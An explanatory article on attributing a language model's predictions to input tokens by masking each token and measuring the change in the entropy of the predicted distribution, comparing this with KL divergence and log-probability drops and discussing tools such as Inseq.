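# Measuring token relevance by masking inputs and tracking the entropy of a language model's predictions

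## Predicted distributions, entropy and input attribution

A language model takes text as input and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might fill a given place in it. To find out which parts of the input a prediction depended on, researchers can hide one part, run the model again and measure how much more or less spread out the probabilities become. The usual measure of spread is entropy, a quantity from information theory. If entropy rises sharply when a word is hidden, that word had been concentrating the probability on fewer options.

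No single paper founded this method, and it has no agreed name. *Entropy-aware Masking for Masked Language Modeling* (2026) already uses the obvious name, "entropy masking", for a training technique that hides the tokens a model finds hard so that the model gets more practice on them. The explanatory method grew out of experiments that covered parts of images, later work that erased words from sentences, and separate research on why models are uncertain. These lines of work differ in what they hide and what they measure, so a result from one may not hold for another.

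### Tokens and predicted distributions

Language models work on tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, an undated blog post, splits the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?" into eight tokens. "Krusty" becomes "Kr" and "usty", "Krab" becomes "Kr" and "ab", and the question mark is its own token. Given this question, the model in the post assigns the highest probability, about 36%, to "No".

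The predicted distribution is the full set of these probabilities at one position, one for each token in the vocabulary, and they add up to 1. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) describe how a model computes it. The network turns the whole input into a single vector (a list of numbers) and multiplies it by a matrix, which gives each vocabulary token a raw score called a logit. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities.

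The position that the distribution describes depends on the type of model. An autoregressive language model, the type behind most chatbots, predicts the next token from the tokens before it. To write a text, it picks a token from the predicted distribution, adds it to the input and predicts again.

A masked language model fills in blanks using the text on both sides. The classic example is *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which uses left and right context together in all its layers. *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2021) illustrates the task with someone who can't believe they spent two hours watching that (blank) movie. The whole sentence, rather than any one neighbouring word, suggests that the missing word is probably negative. Because masked models are trained on such blanks, they already have a symbol for a hidden token. Autoregressive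 models usually have no such symbol, so hiding a token from them requires another method.

Diffusion language models refine a whole sequence over many steps. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) points out that these models have no natural "next token".

### Entropy

In his *Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon looked for a number that would express how uncertain we are of an outcome when we know only the probabilities. He wanted it to vary continuously with the probabilities, and to grow with the number of options when all are equally likely. He also wanted it to add up properly: if we break one choice into two successive choices, the total should stay the same, with the later choice weighted by how often it comes up. Up to a choice of unit, only one formula meets these conditions. For a predicted distribution p it is

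H(p) = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits. Tokens with zero probability add nothing.

| Predicted distribution | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One token has probability 1 | 1 × 0 | 0 bits |
| Two tokens have probability 1/2 each | 2 × (1/2 × 1) | 1 bit |
| Four tokens have probability 1/4 each | 4 × (1/4 × 2) | 2 bits |

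Doubling the number of equally likely tokens adds one bit of entropy. For a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the maximum is about 17.6 bits, which a model would reach only if it assigned every token the same probability.

Real distributions are uneven, and the same formula applies to them. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The choice between the most likely token and the other two is even, so it has an entropy of 1 bit. Half the time, a second choice remains between the other two, at odds of two to one, which has an entropy of 0.92 bits. The total is 1 + ½ × 0.92 = 1.46 bits, the same result as applying the formula directly to the three probabilities.

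The probability of the top token can also measure a model's confidence, and using it instead of entropy often makes little difference. *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming* (2020) compared the two measures at the blank in a set of test sentences, using two BERT models, and found a correlation of −0.89. The two can differ because entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. If the top token has a probability of 50% and one other token has the rest, the entropy is 1 bit. If 1,024 other tokens share the rest equally, the entropy is 6 bits.

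Entropy depends only on the model's own probabilities, so a model can have very low entropy and still be wrong. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) distinguishes entropy from the negative log-likelihood of the true token, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. The two would agree on average if text followed the model's probabilities. In the same paper's measurements on books, entropy fell by 1.3 to 1.4 bits per token as the preceding context grew from sixteen tokens to about a hundred kilobytes. Context as a whole therefore makes predictions much more certain, but it is harder to determine how much of that reduction is due to any particular token.

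### Input attribution and faithfulness

Input attribution gives each input token one score for one prediction. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) define attribution as decomposing a single prediction into contributions from the separate features of the input. A language model makes a prediction for every output token, so each output token has its own set of scores. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* gives the example of an eight-token question and a six-token answer, which have 48 scores in total.

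Attribution scores also depend on which tokens are allowed to receive them. In an example from Nguyen, a model translates "The dog is black" into French as "Le chien est noir". When it predicts "noir", its input contains both the English sentence and the first three French words. If all of these can receive a score, most of the attribution goes to the French words, which strongly suggest what comes next. If only the prompt can, the attribution goes to "black". Nguyen also tested a gradient-based method on 120 factual questions with an open model called OLMoE. The model's own earlier output received 29% of the total attribution and the question 25%. These scores were for predicting the next token given everything already written, so they don't show that the question hardly mattered. Results from masking tokens can be misread in the same way.

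A score is faithful if it reflects what the model used, and plausible if it looks right to people. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, gives the example of a model that continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are" instead of "is". Scores that highlighted "key", the real subject, would be plausible. But if the model had matched its verb to "cabinets", those scores would be unfaithful and would hide the cause of the error from anyone trying to fix it.

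Attribution methods often disagree, so one can't simply trust the majority. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a ranking of features means little until its author states them. For masking, the main assumptions are about what it means for a token to be absent and which property of the output to track.

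Input attribution methods fall into three main families. Perturbation methods change the input, for example by hiding a token, and record how the output changes. Gradient methods use derivatives to estimate how much a tiny change in each token's vector would change the output. Attention methods use the weights the model applies when it combines information from different positions.

Masking tokens and measuring the entropy of the model's predictions is a perturbation method. Its simplest form is leave-one-out, which hides one token at a time while keeping all the others. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) defines leave-one-out for a prompt and a "fixed measurement function", which extracts a number of the researcher's choice from the model's output. That number can be entropy, though researchers tried other measures first.

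### From grey squares to entropy

In an influential early experiment on images, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a classifier had located the object in a photograph or was relying on the surroundings. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, they slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, a procedure now known as occlusion. For a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the square covered the face but left the dog's ball visible, the classifier's top answer became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in one of the upper layers responded to text on the car, but the classifier's answer was most sensitive to the wheel, so the most active feature did not show which part of the picture most affected the answer.

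Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the same idea to language by erasing single words from film reviews and measuring the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct sentiment label. The models relied on emotive words, but to very different degrees. "Greatest" scored 9.46 in a bidirectional network with gated memory and 0.74 in a plain recurrent network. Some words had negative scores, meaning the model did better without them, such as "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a line from a strongly positive review.

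Both experiments tracked the probability of a known correct answer. This works for dog breeds and film reviews, but less well for open-ended text, where many continuations may be equally good. When Liu and colleagues had a small open model translate a line of Dante that has no word-for-word English equivalent, the predicted distribution spread over several phrasings. Scores for any one of those tokens would have explained an arbitrary choice. Liu and colleagues therefore distinguish three things to explain: the logit of a chosen token, the shape of the whole distribution, and the model's confidence. Entropy is a measure of confidence, and it can be calculated from the predicted distribution without knowing a correct answer.

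Chiang and Lee used entropy in this way in 2021. They hid one token in a sentence and recorded the entropy of a masked model's prediction for it, then hid a second token as well. If the entropy at the original position rose, the second token had been helping the model predict the first. They always used the middle token of the sequence as the second token, and searched for the other position where hiding it raised the entropy most. Attribution instead fixes the predicted position and varies the hidden token, but it measures the same quantity.

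Their results are some evidence that the measure tracks real dependence. They trained several small models on artificial data, including one on shuffled blocks of four consecutive numbers, where only tokens up to three places away could help with prediction. When they ran this model on English text, the largest rise in entropy mostly occurred within three tokens of the hidden word, which matches the range of dependence they had built into the training data. However, the models had about 41 million parameters, and the check concerned the typical distance between related tokens, which is much easier to get right than a ranking of the words in one sentence.

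Some related work also alters input tokens but measures how much the predicted distribution changes instead of tracking its entropy. *Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension* (2026) masks a word in BERT and compares the predictions before and after using KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) defines a token's importance by how much the output distribution changes when the token is changed slightly. These findings don't necessarily apply to entropy, because a distribution can change while its entropy stays the same.

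### Relying on a token and being unsure because of it

People use entropy scores to find the tokens a model relied on and to find the tokens that made it unsure. These two purposes are easy to confuse.

Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, studied the sources of uncertainty in general prediction models rather than language models. In their toy example, an outcome follows a bell curve, with one feature, X, setting its centre and another, Z, setting its width. Standard attribution explains the average prediction, so it attributes everything to X and nothing to Z, even though Z is needed to judge how far to trust the prediction. Watson and colleagues divided entropy among the features instead, which gives Z a share. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) describes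 this as a move from explaining predictions to explaining predictive uncertainty.

Chen, Du and Ji (2022), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations*, brought the distinction to text classifiers. In their leading example, a model correctly labels a review as positive, but with only 69% confidence. Removing two words, "dreadful" and "hard", raises that to 93%. They call such words "uncertain words" and the words that support the label "important words". In film reviews, "not" and "no" were among the uncertain words but not the important ones. Chen and colleagues measured the probability of the predicted label rather than entropy. With two labels, however, entropy falls as that probability rises, so the increase from 69% to 93% lowers entropy from about 0.89 bits to 0.37.

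A particular word can raise the entropy of a model's predictions, as "dreadful" does in a glowing review. Shannon proved that knowing one variable never increases uncertainty about another on average, across all the values the known variable could take. His theorem allows a single value to increase uncertainty, and it assumes correct probabilities.

The model must have used "dreadful", because masking it changed the model's confidence. A ranking of the tokens the model relied on should therefore use the size of the change in entropy, whether it is a rise or a fall. A list sorted from the largest rise to the largest fall would put "dreadful" last. Such a list is still useful for finding the tokens that made the model uncertain, which are at the bottom.

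Clarifying ambiguous phrases may be a better way to locate uncertainty than masking them. Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026) take this approach in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*. In one of their examples, a man in a suit walks into "the bank", and the model is asked whether he went there to make a deposit. They add a statement specifying which kind of bank it is, then measure how much the entropy falls over the model's possible answers, grouped by meaning. Masking "bank" would remove the ambiguity along with everything else the word contributes, and might well leave the model less certain than before.

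## The masking procedure, step by step

A researcher makes two decisions before the first run. One is the target position, the place in the text whose predicted distribution needs explaining. The other is the removal rule, the way of hiding a token, such as deleting it or putting a mask symbol in its place (a later section compares the rules). The rest is mechanical:

1. Run the model on the full input and store H, the entropy of the predicted distribution at the target position.
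2. Hide token i, run the model again and store the new entropy at the same position, Hᵢ.
3. Give the token the score Hᵢ − H.
4. Put the token back and do the same for every other token.
5. Rank the tokens by their scores.

The score is the token's entropy shift:

sᵢ = Hᵢ − H

A positive shift means the token made the model more certain, because hiding it spread the probabilities out, and a negative shift means the model was more certain without it. Some software subtracts in the other order, which works just as well, so the sign of a published score is unclear unless its author states the order.

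### A worked example

This example uses the prompt "The capital of France is" and a model that can give only four answers, Paris and three other cities. The probabilities below are invented.

| Input | Paris | Three other cities | Entropy | Entropy shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.90 | 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.62 bits | |
| "France" hidden | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.00 bits | 1.38 bits |
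| "capital" hidden | 0.40 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.85 bits | 1.23 bits |
| "The" hidden | 0.88 | 0.06, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.70 bits | 0.09 bits |

For the full prompt, the four terms of the entropy formula are 0.14, 0.22, 0.15 and 0.11 bits, which add up to 0.62 bits. Paris has 90% of the probability but contributes less than a quarter of the entropy, and the three unlikely cities contribute the rest.

"France" ranks first, "capital" is a close second, and "The" is far behind. The scores are not shares of a total, because these three alone add up to 2.70 bits, and the entropy over four possible answers can't exceed 2 bits.

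Entropy can't fall below zero or rise above log₂ V, where V is the number of possible answers, so every score lies between −H and log₂ V − H. For this prompt the limits are −0.62 and 1.38, and "France" has the highest possible score. No token can have a strongly negative score if the model is almost certain to begin with, or a strongly positive one if its predictions are almost uniform. A score of one bit may therefore be large for one prompt and modest for another, so it is safer to compare tokens within a prompt than across prompts.

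### Signed and absolute scores

Suppose the prompt is "The former capital of France is". France has had several seats of government, and the model now gives the four answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, for an entropy of 1.85 bits. Hiding "former" returns the probability of Paris to 0.90 and the entropy to 0.62 bits. The entropy shift of "former" is 0.62 − 1.85 = −1.23 bits.

The score is negative because "former" changed the question to a harder one, which rightly made the model's predictions less certain. The score doesn't mean that the word had no effect on the predictions, or that they would have been better without it.

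As with "dreadful" in the film review, a ranking of the tokens the model relied on should use the absolute value, |sᵢ|, which puts "former" near the top. It makes sense to store the signed scores and take absolute values later, because the absolute value discards the sign.

A score near zero is harder to interpret because hiding a token can move probability from one answer to another without changing the entropy. This problem is discussed in the next section.

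### Masked language models

A masked language model can read the target token if that token is visible, and BERT has had practice at predicting tokens it can see. Its training procedure selects 15% of the tokens for prediction but leaves a tenth of those unchanged in the input, as *Perturbed Masking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes. Measuring how the context affects the prediction therefore requires hiding the target in both runs.

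The baseline is then the input with only the target, j, hidden. The second run hides i as well. Writing P∖{j} and P∖{i,j} for the model's predictions at position j in the two runs, the score is

s(i → j) = H(P∖{i,j}) − H(P∖{j})

This is the quantity in *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models*. Computing it for every pair of tokens fills a square grid. An attribution for one target uses the scores of all the tokens i for a fixed j. Chiang and Lee's search from the middle token fixes i and varies j instead. If the middle token is at position m = ⌊T/2⌋ in a text of T tokens, the target that it affects most is

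j* = argmax over j of [H(P∖{m,j}) − H(P∖{j})]

The researchers wanted to find out what a model learns from artificial data. They trained several copies of RoBERTa-medium, an eight-layer model closely related to BERT, each on about 100 million tokens of one kind of artificial text. The "words" in these texts were whole numbers, and each text followed a simple rule. To run a model on English, they reassigned each number's vector to an unrelated English token. The models therefore brought no knowledge of what English words mean, so anything they carried over had to concern how tokens in a sequence depend on one another.

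For the English text, Chiang and Lee took sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, because they were longer than those in their other test data. They computed j* for each sentence and counted how far it lay from the middle token. The shuffled blocks of four, described earlier, were one of five kinds of training data whose results they discuss:

| Training data | Tokens that help predict one another | Where the most affected position fell |
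|---|---|---|
| Pairs of neighbours as frequent as in English | Immediate neighbours | In a peak around the middle token |
| Each number appears twice, at most four places apart | The two copies | Close to the middle token |
| Each number appears twice, at most six places apart | The two copies | Close to the middle token, but more spread out |
| Each number appears twice, nested like brackets | The two copies | In alternating high and low counts on either side |
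| Shuffled blocks of four consecutive numbers | Tokens up to three places away | Mostly within three places |

The nested data gives the best evidence that the method works. Chiang and Lee attribute the alternating pattern to "the nature" of that dataset without giving a reason, but the nesting would explain it. If pairs nest like brackets, any two matching numbers enclose only complete pairs, so the number of tokens between them is even and they are always an odd distance apart. A model trained on this data should rely on tokens one, three or five places away and not on those in between, which would produce the alternation. The other results could arise because masking a token always affects predictions at neighbouring positions most, but that can't explain why the counts for the nested data go up and down with distance.

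The counts include only the most affected position in each sentence, so they don't show whether the second and third positions were right or whether the size of a shift means anything. Chiang and Lee present the patterns as histograms, without a statistical test. However, they say that preliminary runs with a twelve-layer model led to the same observations as the rest of their study, which makes it less likely that the results depend on one small model.

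### Measuring representations instead

A year before Chiang and Lee, Wu and colleagues used the same two runs with BERT, masking the target alone and then together with a second token. They mainly measured the Euclidean distance between the model's two representations of the target (the vectors from which it computes its prediction) rather than comparing entropy. As an alternative, they measured how far the probability of the true word fell.

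Their example sentence begins "For those who follow social media transitions on Capitol Hill". "Media" and "on" are both next to "transitions", but "media" is grammatically closer to it. The distance between representations was far greater for "media" and "transitions" than for "on" and "transitions". Double masking can therefore detect more than how far apart two tokens are in the sentence, which is all Chiang and Lee's check tested.

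To test this more widely, Wu and colleagues turned each grid of scores into a tree of grammatical dependencies and compared it with a tree based on linguists' annotations. The figures below show the percentage of words that their trees linked to the right governing word. The baseline links every word to the next one.

| Method | Newspaper sentences of under ten words | Longer, more varied sentences |
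|---|---|---|
| Distance between representations | 58.6 | 41.7 |
| Drop in the true word's probability | 52.7 | 34.1 |
| Link each word to the next | 49.5 | 35.0 |
| Distance, using an untrained BERT | 16.9 | 10.2 |

Distance did better than probability on both sets, and on the second set probability did slightly worse than the simple baseline. One likely reason is that a representation consists of hundreds of numbers, while the probability of the true word is a single number and misses much of what changed. Entropy is also a single number, so it may miss some of the same information, but Wu and colleagues didn't try it.

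Their result doesn't justify using distance for every purpose. A distance is never negative, so it can't separate tokens that made the model more certain from tokens that made it less certain. It also counts changes in the representation that barely affect the prediction. And agreement with linguists measures plausibility more than faithfulness. In "It closed on Sunday", the method made "on" the head of the phrase "on Sunday", while the head in the reference tree was "Sunday". Wu and colleagues note that "on" is also the head under another established annotation scheme, so the scoring counted a defensible answer as an error.

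### Autoregressive models and the last token

With an autoregressive model, the target position comes right after the input, so there is no target token to hide. The basic procedure scores each input token, with one exception.

An autoregressive model predicts a distribution over the next token at every position, so its prediction for the answer is at the last input token. Hiding any earlier token changes the context of that prediction, while hiding the last token changes where the model makes it.

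Deleting the last token of "The capital of France is" leaves "The capital of France". The model then predicts what follows "France", which could be "is", "was", "has" or a comma, so the entropy has little to do with the model's uncertainty about the capital. Replacing "is" with a mask symbol keeps the number of tokens the same, but the model must then predict what follows a symbol that may never have appeared in such a position during training. With either method, "is" can get a large score just because it signals that an answer comes next.

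The simplest solution is to leave the last token out of the ranking, or to report its score separately. Another is to end every prompt with the same words, such as "Answer:", and score only the tokens before them, so that the last token scored is not the last token of the input. Prompts to chat models often end this way already, because the software adds a marker that opens the model's turn.

### Answers of several tokens

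Most answers are longer than one token. If the model wrote a new answer after each masking, the answers would soon diverge, and the fifth token of one would no longer correspond to the fifth token of another. The usual remedy is to have the model answer the full prompt once, then give it that same answer in every later run.

At step t, the input consists of the prompt and the first t − 1 tokens of the fixed answer. Hiding prompt token i gives a shift for that step:

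sᵢ,ₜ = Hᵢ,ₜ − Hₜ

Each prompt token's score is the sum or average of its shifts over all the steps. Within one answer, both give the same ranking, because averaging divides every sum by the same number of steps. The choice matters when comparing answers of different lengths. Sums tend to grow with length, while averaging over more steps lowers the score of a token that mattered at only one step.

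Suppose the question is "Who wrote Hamlet?" and the answer is "William Shakespeare", with each name treated as one token. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that hiding "Hamlet" raises the entropy by 4 bits at "William" but by only 0.2 bits at "Shakespeare", because the surname can mostly be predicted from the first name. The increases add up to 4.2 bits and average 2.1 bits.

If the fixed answer is instead "Hamlet was written by William Shakespeare", its first word restores the word that the masking removed. When the model predicts "William", the play's title is already in the answer, so the shift may almost disappear. The model depends on the title as much as before, but now has a second copy of it. The same problem arises in Nguyen's translation example, where the words already written received most of the relevance. It therefore helps to keep the score for each step and check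 where the shifts occur before adding them up.

Signed shifts can also cancel. If a token lowers entropy by 2 bits at one step and raises it by 2 bits at another, its shifts sum to zero even though it affected both predictions. Summing the absolute values avoids this but loses the direction of each shift.

The sum measures how much more uncertain the model became along the continuation it actually took, which is usually what people want to explain. This differs from the change in the entropy of the answer as a whole, because a fixed answer follows only one continuation. Under Shannon's rule for successive choices, the entropy of a complete answer includes every way the text could continue, weighted by its probability.

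### Entropy as a target in Inseq

Researchers can do part of this procedure with *Inseq*, an open-source Python toolkit for input attribution in models that generate text (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023). It can score a preset answer one token at a time, and it returns a grid with a score for every input token at every step. Sarti and colleagues caution that results for a preset answer need care if the text is very unlike what the model would write on its own.

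Inseq includes leave-one-out masking, which it calls occlusion, and a function that computes the entropy of the predicted distribution. By default, it explains the probability of the next token, according to its tutorial *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution*. A user can choose entropy instead by passing the entropy function's name to the attribution command as the argument "attributed_fn", according to Inseq's documentation page *Step Functions*. The similar argument "step_scores" only reports the entropy at each step next to the attribution scores, without changing them.

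Entropy appears to work with occlusion in Inseq, although the documentation is less clear about this. When a user chooses entropy, the function that runs the model returns the entropy instead of a probability, and occlusion compares the values it returns. A comment in the code mentions custom targets, such as entropy, only for gradient-based methods, but Sarti and colleagues also include perturbation methods, such as occlusion. Inseq warns that a custom target has no effect on some methods, but this applies to methods that ignore the model's output, such as attention weights, and not to occlusion.

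The sign is a different matter. Inseq leaves the masking to Captum, a general attribution library, and Captum subtracts the output for the masked input from the output for the full input. With entropy as the output, this gives H − Hᵢ, the reverse of the entropy shift. Inseq then takes the absolute value, so the sign disappears altogether. The units differ as well, since Inseq's entropy function uses natural logarithms and gives its result in nats. One bit is about 0.69 nats. For two tokens from the invented prompts above, the results would be:

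| Token | Entropy shift | Captum's subtraction | Inseq's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "France" | +1.38 bits | −0.96 nats | 0.96 nats |
| "former" | −1.23 bits | +0.85 nats | 0.85 nats |

Inseq's occlusion scores can therefore rank tokens by how much they affected the model's confidence, but they can't show which tokens made it less confident. A heatmap of these scores would give "France" and "former" almost the same colour.

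By default, Inseq hides a token by replacing it with the tokenizer's symbol for an unknown word, or with the padding symbol if the tokenizer has no unknown-word symbol. It reads the prediction at the last position and scores the last token as it does any other, so users must handle that special case themselves. With autoregressive models, Inseq scores the tokens of the answer so far alongside the prompt. With encoder-decoder models, which process the input and write the output in two separate parts, it scores the answer tokens only if the user asks. Inseq doesn't support masked language models, so repeating Chiang and Lee's experiment would take separate code.

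There are two simple ways to recover the sign. One is to use Captum directly with a function that returns the entropy, then reverse the sign of the result. The other is to mask the tokens oneself, use Inseq to get the entropy at each step for the full and masked prompts, and subtract by hand. Dividing by 0.693 converts the results from nats to bits.

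## What an entropy change measures and what it misses

A language model predicts a distribution p from the full input and a distribution q when one token is masked. The entropy shift, H(q) − H(p), is one way to compare them. Two other common measures use the same two runs.

The log-probability drop follows one chosen output token, y:

d(y) = log₂ p(y) − log₂ q(y)

A positive drop means the input token made y more likely. Li and colleagues used a relative version of this measure when they erased words from film reviews.

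KL divergence compares the whole distributions:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log₂ (p(v)/q(v))

This is the average drop in log-probability over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability given the full input. Kolchinsky and Corominas-Murtra (2019), in *Decomposing information into copying versus transformation*, describe it as the information someone acquires by updating their beliefs from q to p, which statisticians call Bayesian surprise. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. It becomes infinite if a token has zero probability under q but not under p. Softmax gives every token some probability, so this only happens when rounding or truncation turns a small probability into zero.

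Here are the three measures, in bits, for the invented prompts about the capital of France. "Former" comes from the longer prompt, "The former capital of France is".

| Hidden token | Entropy shift | Log-probability drop of "Paris" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "France" | 1.38 | 1.85 | 1.38 |
| "capital" | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.80 |
| "The" | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| "former" | −1.23 | −1.17 | 1.09 |

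For the shorter prompt, all three measures give the same ranking. The KL score for "The" is almost zero because KL shrinks with the square of the change when changes are small, which also matters for gradient methods.

The rows for "capital" and "former" compare the same two distributions in opposite directions. Swapping p and q only reverses the sign of the entropy shift and the log-probability drop. KL goes from 0.80 to 1.09 bits because the weights now come from the other distribution. KL is also never negative, so the 1.09 bits for "former" don't show whether the word made the model more or less certain.

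### How entropy shift and KL divergence are related

Written out, the entropy shift is Σ p(v) log₂ p(v) − Σ q(v) log₂ q(v). Subtracting Σ p(v) log₂ q(v) and adding it back gives

H(q) − H(p) = KL(p‖q) + Σ (p(v) − q(v)) log₂ q(v)

The two measures differ only by the last term. If q is uniform, log₂ q(v) is the same for every token, and the term is zero because the differences p(v) − q(v) sum to zero. This is why "France" scores 1.38 bits on both measures. The term is also zero if hiding the token only moves probability between tokens that are equally likely under q.

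Otherwise, the term depends on where the input token moves probability. "Capital" added probability to Paris, which was already the top answer without it, so the term is positive (0.43 bits) and the entropy shift is larger than KL. If a token moves probability towards answers that were unlikely without it, the term is negative and can cancel KL completely.

A real q is rarely close to uniform. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared the predictions of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model with the overall token frequencies in its training data. Predictions with higher entropy were closer to these frequencies, with a correlation of −0.63 between entropy and KL distance from them. When an important token is masked, the model may therefore favor common words instead of giving all words equal probability, in which case the two measures will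 differ.

### A token can change the answer and score zero

Suppose the prompt is "The shop is not open today. Can customers go in? Answer:" and the model gives "No" a probability of 0.9 and "Yes" 0.1. Deleting "not" swaps the two probabilities.

| Measure | Calculation | Score of "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy shift | 0.47 − 0.47 | 0 bits |
| Log-probability drop of "No" | log₂ (0.9/0.1) | 3.17 bits |
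| KL divergence | 0.9 × 3.17 − 0.1 × 3.17 | 2.54 bits |

The word "not" decided the answer, but masking it leaves the entropy unchanged because entropy depends only on the list of probabilities, not on which tokens have them. Taking the absolute value of the score doesn't help, since the score is zero. The entropy could also stay the same if a researcher replaced "France" with "Italy" instead of masking it, since a model might predict Rome as confidently as it predicted Paris.

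One word can change a real model's answer. *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming* describes an experiment by Kassner and Schütze in which the larger version of BERT completed "Platonism is named after" with "Cicero" instead of "Plato" when "Cicero?" came before the sentence. If the model was about equally sure of both answers, hiding "Cicero" would change the answer but barely change the entropy.

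Exact cancellation should be rare, but partial cancellation is enough to distort a ranking. If deleting "not" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.9 to 0.2, instead of to 0.1, entropy would change by only 0.25 bits, while the KL divergence would be 1.65 bits. A word that only made the model slightly more confident could easily rank above "not".

The log-probability drop ignores how the other answers share the remaining probability. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and hiding a token swaps the last two. The drop for the top answer and the entropy shift are both zero, but the KL divergence is 0.6 bits.

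This weakness doesn't matter if the question is about one particular word. *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming* measured how much more likely "pilot" became in "I want to become a (blank)" when the word in front was "airplane" rather than "table". Across 2,112 sets of words, the related word raised the target word's probability most when the sentence itself gave few clues, and often lowered it when the sentence was highly predictive. A KL score would have mixed these effects with changes in the probability of every other word in the vocabulary.

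### Averaging over the words that could have been there

So far, q has been whatever the model predicted after the masking. Information theory gives it a more exact meaning. Imagine that we know every token except one, and that the missing token takes the value x with probability w(x). If p_x is the model's prediction when the token is x, the right prediction for someone who can't see the token is the average

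q = Σ w(x) p_x

Obtaining this average for a real model is difficult, and the choice of removal rule largely determines how close q comes to it. But if q is the correct average, the last term of the identity averages to zero over the token's values, because the p_x average to q. Entropy shift and KL then have the same mean:

Σ w(x) [H(q) − H(p_x)] = Σ w(x) KL(p_x‖q) = I(X; Y)

I(X; Y) is the mutual information between the token and the prediction. It is the standard measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is never negative.

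The scores for individual words can still be very different. Suppose the word before "open" in the sentence about the shop is "not" 10% of the time and "still" the other 90%. The average prediction then gives "No" a probability of 0.18.

| Word | How often it occurs | Probability of "No" | Entropy shift | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 10% | 0.9 | 0.21 bits | 1.79 bits |
| "still" | 90% | 0.1 | 0.21 bits | 0.04 bits |
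| Weighted average | | 0.18 | 0.21 bits | 0.21 bits |

The entropy shift for "not" is no longer zero, because q, the prediction made without knowing the word, now allows for both words and is less certain than the prediction after either one. "Not" and "still" get the same entropy shift because the model is equally sure of its answer after either. KL is much higher for "not", which moved the prediction far from q, than for "still", which mostly confirmed what was already likely.

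A poor removal rule breaks the link with mutual information. If masking produces some other distribution, r, instead of the correct average q, the mean scores become

mean KL = I(X; Y) + KL(q‖r)

mean entropy shift = I(X; Y) + H(r) − H(q)

A mask symbol that distorts the model's predictions can only raise the mean KL score, which makes tokens look more important on average. But it can move the mean entropy shift in either direction, so tokens could also look less important, for instance if the symbol leads the model to predict one filler word with high confidence.

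### Additive or non-negative

Neuroscientists faced the same choice between entropy reduction and KL divergence when measuring how much information a nerve cell's response gives about one stimulus. DeWeese and Meister (1999), in *How to measure the information gained from one symbol*, objected that the usual measure didn't add up over successive observations. They proposed another and proved that it was the only additive one. Bezzi (2006), in *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus*, identifies their measure as the reduction in entropy and the older one as KL divergence.

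It is easy to see why entropy adds up. If a reader learns one token and then another, the middle entropy cancels:

[H(q) − H(p₁)] + [H(p₁) − H(p₁₂)] = H(q) − H(p₁₂)

Here p₁ is the prediction after one token and p₁₂ the prediction after both. KL scores don't cancel this way. Suppose the model starts with "Yes" and "No" at 50% each, one token raises "Yes" to 90%, and the next raises "No" to 90%. The entropy reductions are 0.53 bits and zero, which add up to the total reduction of 0.53 bits. The KL scores for the two steps are 0.53 and 2.54 bits, but the KL from start to finish is 0.53 bits. The two steps add up to more than that because the prediction moved one way and then back past its starting point.

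Entropy changes add up to the total change when tokens are revealed one at a time and each score takes account of the tokens already visible. Leave-one-out scores need not add up this way because each token is measured with all the others in place, which is why the three scores for the France prompt could add up to more than the maximum entropy.

KL does add up over several predictions made from the same input. In *Coordinate invariance as a fundamental constraint...*, Kostal and D'Onofrio (2018) treat this as the more basic requirement and argue that KL's failure to add up over successive stimuli shouldn't discourage anyone from using it. Dividing credit among input tokens needs additivity over successive stimuli, which only entropy has. For scoring an answer several tokens long, either measure works, because both add up over predictions.

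Entropy reduction can be negative, which is the drawback of its additivity. Bezzi's example is a place cell, a brain cell that fires when a rat is in one particular spot. Outside the spot the cell is silent, so its response is completely predictable. Inside, its firing rate varies, and if it varies enough, the entropy there is higher than the average over the whole track. The cell's own spot is then the least informative place on the track by entropy reduction, but the most informative by KL. "Former" is a similar case in the France prompts.

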